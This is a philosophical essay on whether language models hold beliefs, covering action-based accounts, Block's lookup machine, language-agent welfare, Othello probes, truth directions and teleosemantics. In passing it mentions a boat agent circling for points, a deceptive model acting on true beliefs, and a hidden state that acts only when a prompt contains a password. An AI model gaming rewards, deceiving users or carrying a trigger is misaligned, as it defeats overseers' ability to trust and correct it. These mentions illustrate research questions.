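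But by this definition, the electrician believes that the wire is live. The definition also gives odd results for the patient with z = 0.15. When missing a case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary screening, the model recommends screening, as it would if it knew that the patient was ill. When missing a case is only twice as bad, it recommends against screening, as it would if it knew that the patient was healthy. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model believes that the patient is ill in the first prompt but not in the second. Its estimate is the same in both, so a degree of belief explains both choices better.

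Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the usual tools for looking inside a model can't rule out that it only accepts propositions, rather than believing them. An accepted proposition may guide a model's outputs, fit with other propositions and turn up in many domains, just as a belief would. Friedman and Duede follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that beliefs depend on evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts varies with the practical stakes. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see which makes a difference.

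Smolin and Wilder's experiment goes some way towards inferring one belief from many decisions, although they didn't design it for this. The relative penalty for a missed case ranges from 2 to 19. For the strongest models, one value of z predicts decisions across this range, with thresholds close to the instructed ones. If these models merely accepted whatever was safest, their stated probabilities should have predicted their choices poorly.

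Points in an imaginary bet are small stakes. Friedman and Duede would vary much more, including the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation. A coding agent might estimate a 5 per cent chance that its change will break the site, then deploy it at once for a hobby project but rerun every test first for a bank. Acting differently on the same estimate would be consistent with belief. If the estimate fell to 1 per cent when the user was in a hurry, that would look more like acceptance, or perhaps wishful thinking. Friedman and Duede add that an agent may have different beliefs in different contexts, so failing to find a single z wouldn't prove that it had no beliefs.

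Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour before mechanisms. They report that critics of a similar trend in neuroscience remarked that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Their advice about the order of research is good, but it doesn't imply that behaviour is all there is to belief, and they largely set aside whether models have beliefs at all. Even someone who thinks beliefs are inner states needs to know what those states are supposed to explain.

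### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block described the best-known counterexample to behavioural accounts of the mind. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, and a machine stores them all. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. When the person replies, it searches again using the whole exchange so far. The machine could converse as well as its programmers, but it only looks up replies, and Block thought it obvious that it has no intelligence of its own.

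A much smaller table could match a model in Smolin and Wilder's study. With 500 cases in each of three domains and 16 questions per case, it would need 24,000 entries. Their method uses only the outputs, so the inferred beliefs would be exactly the same for the table as for the model that filled it. A larger table could also cover new patients. A profile has 12 items, and if each took one of three values, there would be 3^12 = 531,441 possible profiles and about 8.5 million answers, which would fit on a memory stick.

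In Werewolf, by contrast, a 300-word transcript with just ten plausible choices for each word has 10^300 possible versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A defender of action-based accounts can say that no machine of this kind will ever exist for anything as rich as conversation. This is a good reply as far as the evidential claim goes. A language model with a few hundred billion weights can't store an answer to every transcript, so if it responds coherently to new ones, it must be computing its responses rather than looking them all up.

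The lookup-table machine is a problem for the constitutive claim even though it is too big to build. If behaving in certain ways is all there is to believing, then anything that behaves in those ways believes, including this machine. Dennett's condition doesn't clearly exclude it either. We could predict what it does by consulting its table, but it would be far quicker to assume it believes the patient is probably ill. Schwitzgebel can deny that it is a full believer if it has no conscious experience, but then full belief depends on something other than action.

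Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a condition that would exclude Block's machine for another reason. On their view, a system lacks beliefs if the explanation of each of its actions involves someone else's thoughts about that very action. They think this is why nobody credits a marionette with beliefs, however complex its behavior, since the puppeteer thinks about each movement. They also use the condition to deny beliefs to characters in novels and to corporations such as Microsoft, which can't sue anyone unless a lawyer thinks about filing the papers. Block's machine fails because a programmer thought about every line before adding it to the table. A chatbot would mostly pass, because its raters judged earlier replies and not the one it is giving now, though a refusal that a developer had written in advance would count as the developer's.

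The condition correctly rules out Block's original machine, but it depends on where the behaviour came from. A table filled by an enormous accident, without a programmer, would meet the condition but presumably have no more beliefs than the original.

### Model, conversation or persona

It is usually clear whose belief is being discussed, but with a language model the believer could be the trained network, a particular conversation with it, or a character it adopts. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave this question open in their work on role-play. According to the comment on pauldfr, Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation with a model as a separate agent with its own beliefs, as does the philosopher David Chalmers. Wilder considers whether a model might be a platform that can run agents with different beliefs.

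Smolin and Wilder investigated how much a model's belief about a case depends on the particular conversation. They took 30 cases in each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without telling them to settle on a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variance in the answers to a case. If all the answers to a case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those that followed the same piece of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7.

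The model had received no new information about the patient in between. Its reasoning differed because it samples its words partly at random, and its final belief differed too. In a further test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, decisions made after one piece of reasoning helped predict the answers given after another, but decisions made after the same piece usually predicted them better, sometimes much better.

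These results favour attributing beliefs at two levels. The network has a general tendency to judge a given patient in a certain way, much like a standing belief, and each conversation develops its own opinion. This seems right for the coding agent, whose belief that the tests pass belongs to this morning's session, not to every session that runs on the same weights. The level at which we attribute beliefs also affects what counts as incoherence. If one conversation concludes that a player is a werewolf and another that he isn't, the network has contradicted itself only if the network is the believer. An action-based account therefore has to identify the believer before it can determine which actions to count together. Smolin and Wilder's method can compare the candidate believers by how well each predicts behaviour.

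### From desires to welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use action-based accounts to argue that some AI systems may have lives that go well or badly. Their main example is a language agent, a language model inside a larger program that records the agent's observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

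This agent meets Stalnaker's definitions because it was disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about a good party if its observations were correct. It also meets the interpretationist's standard, because little besides the goal of a party connects all those conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires under every viable theory of these two kinds. They are more doubtful about a language model on its own, which may not have desires stable enough to make it an agent. Smolin and Wilder's findings don't change that, since the goals in their experiment came from the prompt.

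Drawing conclusions about welfare requires a separate theory. According to desire satisfactionism, which is popular among philosophers and economists, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, if the party planner has desires, a successful party is good for it and a failed one is bad. Theories that list objective goods, such as knowledge and achievement, lead to a similar conclusion. Hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, supports that conclusion only on some accounts of pleasure, such as those that explain it in terms of desire.

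Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a sleeper's life can improve if their desires come true overnight. One might answer that the sleeper is capable of consciousness, but then a being that never had an experience could have welfare merely because it could have had one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that acts exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. They say that if its achievements didn't benefit it before, adding this experience doesn't change that. That seems right, but a defender of consciousness can say that welfare requires experiences connected to what the being cares about, and the white field has no such connection.

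Another objection is that the desires in question are only dispositions to act. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only attraction matters for welfare. Someone with a compulsion to turn on radios gains nothing by turning them on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might consist in acting through reasoning about one's basic goals, rather than from habit or compulsion, and the party planner does reason about its goals. But if attraction also involves feeling, an account of desire based on action leaves out part of what matters for welfare.

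They think it reasonable to give a significant probability to the idea that language agents have welfare, though they don't claim to have proved it. They urge extreme caution in how we treat such systems.

Caution requires knowing what a system wants, which is hard to determine when different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that, on Stalnaker's theory, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs. The boat that circled for points was doing very well if it wanted points, but every lap made things worse for it if it hated points and chose its actions badly. We have better evidence than behaviour for the party planner's goal, because its program stores the goal as an English sentence and consults it when making plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that the agent therefore also satisfies representationalists.

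## Looking inside: a board-game network and the search for a truth direction

The party planner's goal is easy to find because its program stores the goal as a sentence. A neural network stores no such sentence, so anything it represents must be in its weights or activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) still think that these numbers are the best place to look for a language model's beliefs. They argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but we can read and change every number in a model, whereas we have little access to a person's brain.

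One reason they distrust behaviour is that the usual ways of eliciting an honest opinion depend on payment. Under a rule called the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of x in a proposition receives $1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and $1 − x² if it is false. A person with a credence of 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents by announcing 0.9, so they have a reason to be honest. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. This worry looks less serious now that Smolin and Wilder have found strong models betting consistently for imaginary points, but consistent bets don't show whether a single inner state produces them all.

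### A network that never saw the board

The best-known search for a representation inside a network used the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs enclosed in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the same kind as a language model, to predict a legal next move from lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, and point out that its training games consisted of random legal moves. Its training therefore did not reward good play, unlike that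 of systems such as AlphaZero, which are trained to win.

After training, the network gave legal moves high probability. It can't have memorised them, because there are far too many possible games. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know who owns each disc, and a disc's owner can change several times. So either the network tracks the board in some way, or it uses shortcuts that make this unnecessary.

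Li and colleagues used probes to find out. They ran the network on many games and saved its activations and the actual board position after each move. They then trained a probe, a classifier separate from the network, to predict what was on each square from the activations alone. A good test of a probe uses games it was not trained on.

The simplest kind of probe is linear. After each move, a layer of this network holds 512 numbers, which we can call h. For each square i and each thing c that could be on it (a disc of one kind, a disc of the other, or nothing), the probe has 512 weights of its own, w_ic, and computes:

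score(i, c) = w_ic · h

In other words, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For each square, it then picks the c with the highest score. Li and colleagues got better results from non-linear probes, which are small neural networks. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these probes misread only 1.7 per cent of the squares.

### Why editing matters more than accuracy

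The low error rate doesn't yet show that the network represents the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two other possibilities. The activations might only record the moves so far, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could work out the position from those moves. Or the network might contain an accurate record of the board that it never uses. The probe would be just as accurate if we cut every connection between that record and the network's output.

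Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent a disc as belonging to the other player, then let the network finish its computation. Suppose an opposing disc sits directly between an empty square and a disc belonging to the player about to move. Playing on the empty square would enclose the opposing disc, so the move is legal. If the middle disc belonged to the player instead, the move would enclose nothing in that row. If the network relies on the information that the probe found, editing the middle disc's owner should make it give this move a lower probability and favour moves that would be legal on the altered board.

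The network's predictions did change in this way. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't just have been reproducing the usual continuations of such games. The result is informative because the predictions changed to fit the new board, whereas editing almost any part of a network will change its output somehow.

In other systems, accurate probes and successful edits do not always occur together. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied models reading sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces symbols whose probabilities depend on the current state. For example, a machine might be either working or faulty, and show a red light 10 per cent of the time if working and 70 per cent if faulty. An observer who is 80 per cent sure that it is working sees a red light. The weight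 for "working" is now 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the observer should be only 36 per cent sure that it is working.

The researchers trained probes to read this kind of probability off the activations. In the model OLMo-2-1B, the probes were accurate, but even replacing all the activations at the place being tested didn't change the model's predictions as expected. Another experiment had the same outcome in the earliest layers. Perhaps the models recomputed the probability later from the earlier symbols. Someone who relied on the probes alone would have credited these states with a role they didn't have.

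### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues' probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board well if it used the categories "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, explain why this is the more natural description. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and the same rules apply to both, so it has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's but doesn't have to track which colour each player has.

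Suppose a black disc stays on D4 for ten moves without being flipped. It is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, so the network's pattern for D4 alternates. A linear probe for "black" has fixed weights, so it can't identify the disc as black on both players' turns. A non-linear probe can combine the pattern with information about whose turn it is, which would explain how Li and colleagues' probes could be so accurate despite being trained to detect black and white rather than "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues could also control the network by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, which changed a disc's owner in its representation of the board.

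Friedman and Duede cite the two descriptions as an example of how easily researchers project their own concepts onto a network. The warning is fair, but here the researchers corrected the mistake, and the better description fits the network's task.

An action-based account assigns the same content. We can count a prediction as successful if the move is legal, which is a reasonable standard because predicting legal moves is all the network does and all it was trained to do. The state for D4 affects predictions about moves along its row, column and diagonals. Those predictions depend on different other discs, but they all depend on D4 holding an opposing disc. We found Nora's belief about the beer in the same way, by comparing her errands. With Nora we had to assume that one state caused all the errands, whereas here the edits are evidence that one state contributes to all the predictions.

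Later experiments strengthened the evidence for an inner board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned similar features of the board, and the researchers could match those features to the real board without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the original network relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb to predict moves. They add that Othello is a bit like a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't, so tracking the board falls well short of understanding how physical things behave.

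### When matching structure is enough

The inner board is good evidence for structural accounts of content, which compare inner states to a map. Goldstein and Levinstein give other examples. GPT-3 had only ever processed text. Researchers showed it grids of 0s containing a single 1 and labelled a few with directions such as north and east. It could then label grids where the 1 was to the south or west, even when the researchers had rotated all the directions. In Llama-2 models, a linear probe can recover the rough map positions of cities and landmarks from the activations their names produce.

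But a matching structure is easy to find. If we swap the rows and columns of an Othello board, every straight line stays straight, the opening position is unchanged, and the legal moves are the old ones with their names swapped. So the network's inner board matches this reflected board as well as it matches the real one. Structure alone can't determine whether a state is about C4 or D3. A state is about C4 because of its connection to the inputs and outputs that we call "C4".

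The philosopher Iwan Williams accepts that a match between inner structure and the world isn't enough for representation. In his view, the structure represents something in the world if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. The Othello edits are the kind of evidence he needs. But this version of the structural account adopts much of success semantics, since we need to know what the system is doing, and what counts as doing it well, before we can say what its states are about.

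Williams also sees a difficulty for models that deal only with text. Suppose every atlas and website puts a small town 50 miles too far north. A model trained on those texts will put it there too, and will still predict other texts about the town very well, because its success depends on where people say the town is. A model that also directed delivery vans would send them to the wrong place if it relied on that location. That would give us a better reason to say that its inner map was about the town itself.

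A similar ambiguity affects the hidden Markov models. A language model might represent the hidden state of the process or only how likely each symbol is to come next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this for 40 such processes, using ordinary language models that had read at least 15,000 symbols. The researchers compared how well linear probes recovered the hidden-state probabilities with how well they should do if the model tracked only next-symbol probabilities. The activations contained extra information about the hidden state, roughly as much as the theory predicted for each process. For one process, called Mess3, the two kinds of probability are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could separate them, and the researchers found no extra information, as expected. In such a case, probing cannot settle what the model represents, just as behaviour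 could not in some of the earlier examples.

### A direction for truth

A probe for the Othello board looks for 64 particular facts. To find a language model's beliefs in general, researchers would like something more ambitious, namely a pattern that marks any sentence as true or false whatever it is about. They give the model many true and false sentences, save the activations for each, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest candidate, used by Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, is the difference between the two averages:

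θ = (average for true sentences) − (average for false sentences)

A sentence whose activations lie far along θ is one that the model supposedly treats as true.

In an earlier attempt, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes were very accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they tried sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues used another method, looking for a pattern that gives consistent answers for a sentence and its negation, without labelling sentences as true or false. This method also proved unreliable when Levinstein and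 Herrmann rephrased sentences using negation.

Friedman and Duede summarise a later explanation by Bürger and colleagues, who proposed that language models have two directions related to truth. One, t_g, separates true from false statements in general. The other, t_p, also depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In the table's invented example, truth and falsity have effects of equal size along each direction.

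| Statement | Position along t_g | Position along t_p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two directions and may use their sum, in which case it will classify affirmative statements perfectly but fail to separate true negated statements from false ones. If the effect along t_p were larger, the probe would systematically misclassify the negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can find t_g.

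Marks and Tegmark's results fit this picture. They found noticeably different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. But in large enough models, a probe trained on one set of statements often worked on another. One of them, commenting on the post *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise*, reports that truth probes generalised better as LLaMA-2 models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. For more complicated sentences, probes worked better at later layers, which makes sense if the model evaluates A and B separately before it evaluates "A and B".

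Marks and Tegmark also edited the activations. By pushing them along the supposed truth direction, they could reverse a model's verdict on whether a statement was true or false. The direction therefore affects the model's output, at least when the model is asked for a verdict about truth.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether such a state is belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

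Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about matters where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but we don't assume the same about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the model's opinions be reasonable, since a model trained on misleading text might have reasonable but false opinions. They decided against this because truth is easier to check than reasonableness and explains success better.

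Coherence means that the state should represent a sentence and its negation as opposites, give the same result for different wordings of one claim, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects, so that a probe trained on claims about cities could also detect beliefs about numbers or job candidates. Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as one relies on a belief.

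Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four. They used linear probes on the main stream of activations and on individual attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

| Standard | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguish true from false statements well |
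| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training probes on varied data gives truth directions that are consistent across subjects |
| Use | Pushing activations along these directions reliably changes behaviour |

The results for individual heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, under some standard philosophical theories, language models can have attitudes such as belief.

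This is the most favourable evidence so far for finding beliefs by looking inside a model, but meeting some of the standards shows more than meeting others. Uniformity is easier to achieve when the probe is trained on varied data. Achieving it that way shows that one direction can work for many subjects, but Herrmann and Levinstein wanted uniformity so that we could read a model's opinions on subjects where we have no answers to train on. The coherence result is perhaps more worrying, because a pattern that gives different readings for two wordings of the same claim may be tracking the wording.

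### True, or widely believed?

Researchers can label sentences as true or false only when nobody disputes the answer. But the true ones are then also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detects any of these properties will do almost as well as one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a probe that detects whether a sentence is "true and believed by most Westerners".

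Testing for coherence is of limited help in finding a pattern that marks truth. What is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories is about as coherent as what is true in the real London, so a pattern that marked truth in some story would also pass the test. Majority opinion is less coherent, because 60 per cent of people may believe one claim and 60 per cent another while only 20 per cent believe both. But nearly everyone accepts the facts in the data, so this makes little difference here.

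We can check whether the probe is detecting popular opinion by including common mistakes, such as the claim that Napoleon was unusually short. If the probe classifies that sentence as false, it isn't simply detecting what most people think. Expert opinion is harder to rule out because researchers generally rely on experts to decide which sentences are true. A better test would use facts about which experts have no opinion, such as whether a coding agent's tests passed this morning. The probe might then be detecting whether the log records a pass, rather than whether the tests passed. We can separate the two by leaving an old log in place and giving the agent another way to find out the result.

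If we always chose the content that makes a state most accurate, we would leave no room for error. Accuracy seemed a good reason to say that the detector of safe crates represented safety, since it was right more often about the crates than about the rater. But the imaginary chatbot trained on church texts in 1543, in the version where it sincerely holds that the sun goes round the earth, is in a state that is wrong about astronomy and right about what the Church teaches. If we choose the more accurate content, the chatbot has a true belief about Church teaching and no false belief about the sun. Simple causal theories had the same problem with the frog that sometimes snapped at bees.

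To explain why the chatbot is wrong about the sun, we have to look at how it uses the state. If it used the state only to answer questions about doctrine, we could say that the state was about doctrine. If it also used the state to predict where the planets will be next month, and kept doing so after being told that the Pope had changed his mind, the better interpretation is that it is mistaken about the sky. We couldn't decide between these interpretations from a probe's accuracy or the coherence of its readings.

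### How the use standard brings action back

Herrmann and Levinstein think a belief should guide action, so their fourth standard requires the inner state to do so. In their example, someone who wants to save money is choosing between two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. A model should recommend the cheaper one. Suppose we edit the state that marks "75 is bigger than 50" as true so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was using that state to compare the prices.

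This is a stronger test than asking the model whether a statement is true. A direction that reversed its answers to such questions might only control the choice between the words "true" and "false". In the record-player case, neither word appears in the answer, so the edit has to change the answer by affecting the reasoning about prices. An even better test would change beliefs about umbrellas, prices and cake recipes, and check in each case whether the advice changes to match.

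*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) offers evidence from a different kind of behaviour, in which a language model takes back an answer it has just given. Yang and Jia found that models did this only when an internal measure of belief indicated that the answer was wrong, and that steering the measured state changed whether they retracted. Steering it towards "incorrect" also encouraged the model to check its answer, so the state affects more than what the model says about truth. The state often did not match the model's replies to separate factual questions, which is a problem for methods such as MASK that take those replies as the model's beliefs.

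But to apply the use standard, we again need to know what the model is trying to do, because that determines how an edit should change its behaviour. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, though the two will act on them very differently. If we make a deceptive model believe that the cheaper of two record players is the more expensive one, its advice may improve. The expected change was easy to work out for Othello, and it is also easy for grammar, where changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely as the next word and "are" less likely. When we don't know a system's goals, an edit can show that a state affects behaviour but may not show what the state means.

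### Whether models have the rest of what belief requires

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the conditions for representation set by the main theories. The models' activations carry information, affect what the models do, support something like ordinary reasoning, match the structure of the world, and result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Behaviour in games suggests that some models form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. On their view, a model might represent that Paris is in France without believing it, if nothing in the model could count as acting on that representation to pursue a goal.

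Critics could object that we can't settle what a system represents first and leave action until later if, as Williams holds, a structure has content only when the system exploits it for some task. This hardly matters for the Othello network, whose only task is to predict moves. But what a language model's state is about may depend on whether the model is reproducing text, pleasing a user or planning a route.

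Researchers have also found structure that looks like planning. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes become active before it writes the line that ends with one. Williams argues that features like these have some of the characteristics of intentions. But alternatives the model doesn't choose still influence what it writes, so it seems less committed to its choice than someone with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another open. They may be right, but to find out whether the model is keeping its options open or is merely undecided, we would have to see what it does when its first choice becomes impossible.

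David Chalmers calls the attempt to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire "propositional interpretability". Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough for this, because a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might be active whether the model believes that the bridge is closed, wants it to be closed or is writing a story in which it is closed. Chalmers suggests aiming for a running record of a system's attitudes, including the content and kind of each. Truth probes are a small step towards this because they classify how the model treats a whole sentence, but researchers have to supply the sentence. A probe could help us check whether a coding agent believes that its tests pass, but to find out whether it also believes that the log is out of date, we would have to think of testing for that belief too.

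Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that any internal method is necessary or sufficient for finding mental states. Friedman and Duede describe their thought experiment, in which something governs how the brain behaves without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Researchers who only recorded neurons firing would never find it, so a search limited to one kind of component can miss something important. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, because everything a language model computes passes through its weights and activations. If researchers miss a belief there, it is because they looked for the wrong pattern.

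### Replacing the action-based account or adding to it

Editing a network's internal states can provide evidence that its behaviour can't. An edit can show that one state contributes to the answers to many different questions, whereas Smolin and Wilder could only show that one number predicts them. It can also distinguish the Othello network from a version of Block's lookup table that would make the same predictions but have no state for D4 that we could change. Both results are a problem for the view that belief is only outward behaviour.

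They are less of a problem for success semantics. Whyte's formula already starts with an inner state that causes actions, and it identifies the state's content by when those actions succeed. Probes and edits help to identify the state, and the formula helps to choose between contents that fit it equally well. On the evidence from Othello, the two approaches work best together. Where they disagree, as about a detector whose labels only ever win approval, I think the internal evidence should count for more if the same state would also guide actions with other aims. If it wouldn't, being right about crates more often than about the rater isn't enough to make it a belief about crates.

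The remaining case is an accurate state that drives no output, such as the idle detector of safe crates. Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard excludes it, as Harding's conditions did.

Many real cases will be less clear than this. Friedman and Duede remark that a model with a truth direction it rarely or never used would be very unlike us. Suppose a state affects no output on any prompt that researchers try, but would guide the model's answers if the prompt contained a certain password. A dispositionalist can say the model has a belief it rarely acts on, like someone who knows a fact that never comes up. Replacing the activations on the tested prompts would not reveal the state's role, because the state doesn't affect the output there. Researchers would have to find the password, or trace the state's connections and find a path to the output that is inactive on those prompts.

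## Identical networks with different histories

Probes and edits show what a network's weights make it compute. Two networks with the same weights will therefore give the same results on every probe, edit and behavioural test, even if they acquired those weights in different ways. If the networks differ in what they believe, the difference must come from something outside them, and many philosophers think it comes from the networks' histories.

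The network that learned to predict Othello moves has a state that marks the square D4 as holding an opposing disc. Three networks could have exactly that network's weights but different histories. Developers could train the first on lists of moves and make the second by copying the first one's file. A random number generator could set the weights of the third and, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, produce the same numbers.

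The chance network resembles Swampman, from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule replica of Davidson, which walks off, speaks English and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts, because nothing in its past connected it with the things it seemed to talk about. One might have expected him, as an interpretationist, to credit it with beliefs.

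| Network | D4 state's content on success semantics | On a structural account | On teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | D4 holds an opposing disc | D4 holds an opposing disc | D4 holds an opposing disc |
| Copied | D4 holds an opposing disc | D4 holds an opposing disc | D4 holds an opposing disc |
| Set by chance | D4 holds an opposing disc | D4 holds an opposing disc | None |

Success semantics treats the chance network like the others only if predicting a legal move counts as success for it. Counting this as success seemed reasonable for the trained network, but nobody trained the chance network to do anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, final version 2026) discusses a language model that gets its weights by chance, and argues that there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes.

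A success theorist can reply that success depends on desires, and that Whyte's reinforcement clause, read counterfactually, concerns what *would* satisfy a desire. Swampman has never drunk anything, but drinking would end his thirst. This reply works for Swampman but not for an Othello network, which has no thirst and receives no reinforcement once its weights are fixed. The structural account faces the same problem if, as Iwan Williams holds, a structure has content only when it helps to explain a system's success.

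Every chatbot in use runs on a copy of weights that developers trained elsewhere, so a theory on which copies have no content would imply that no chatbot in use has any. Teleosemantics avoids this result because functions pass from earlier versions of a thing to later ones, and a copy has its weights because training favoured them in the original.

### How selection gives a state its content

Teleosemantics begins with biological function. On the standard theory, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that explains why the trait is still around. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. A thing can have a function it is unable to perform. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. This allows the theory to account for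 error, since a state whose function is to occur when there is an eagle can also occur when there isn't one.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the next step with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees. They look up at the eagle call and down at the snake call. Following Ruth Millikan, Papineau distinguishes the producer of a signal, here the monkey that calls, from its consumer, the monkey that responds. He then describes any such system with four letters:

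- R is the signal (the eagle call).
- B is the consumer's response (looking up).
- E is what the consumer's response is for (avoiding capture).
- C is the condition that ensures that B leads to E (an eagle is overhead).

The signal R represents C, whatever usually causes the call. Suppose ignoring a real eagle harms a monkey 1,000 times as much as the effort of looking up. Looking up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000, so clouds and aeroplanes could set off nearly all the calls. The calls would still mean "eagle", because looking up at a cloud does a monkey no good, and monkeys have the call today only because of the occasions when there was an eagle. The same analysis applies inside one animal, with its visual system as the producer and the system that controls its movements as the consumer.

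Fred Dretske's version depends more on the producer. In his view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can get this function through learning. Suppose a young bird has a visual state that tends to occur when there is a fly in front of it. Pecking then brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state came to control pecking because it indicated flies, so indicating flies became its function. If a speck of dirt later triggers the state, it misrepresents the speck as a fly.

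An example from Paul Pietroski shows that the content we assign to a state can depend on whether we look at what the state responds to or at what it is good for. Creatures called kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunts them at dawn. A mutation leads some kimu to approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise. The snorf can't follow them there, and the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state that makes these kimu approach red things represents red. On Papineau's scheme, it represents something like the absence of snorf, because approaching red things benefits a kimu only when it leads the kimu away from snorf.

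Papineau defends this result, arguing that a state whose only effect is to get a kimu away from snorf may well represent snorf. If the kimu also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, the shared condition for all these actions to succeed might be that something is red, and the state would then represent red. He is using the same method that was used to find the content of Nora's belief about the beer, with functions in place of her desires.

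### Letting function settle what a desire is for

Success semantics needs desires to give the content of beliefs, and beliefs to give the content of most desires. Papineau avoids this circle by treating a desire as a biological device with a specific function, a notion he takes from Karen Neander. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It has many further useful effects, such as supplying the brain with oxygen, but it shares responsibility for those with the lungs and other organs. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. The desire has performed that function once the person drinks, even if a stomach disorder means that the water does them no good.

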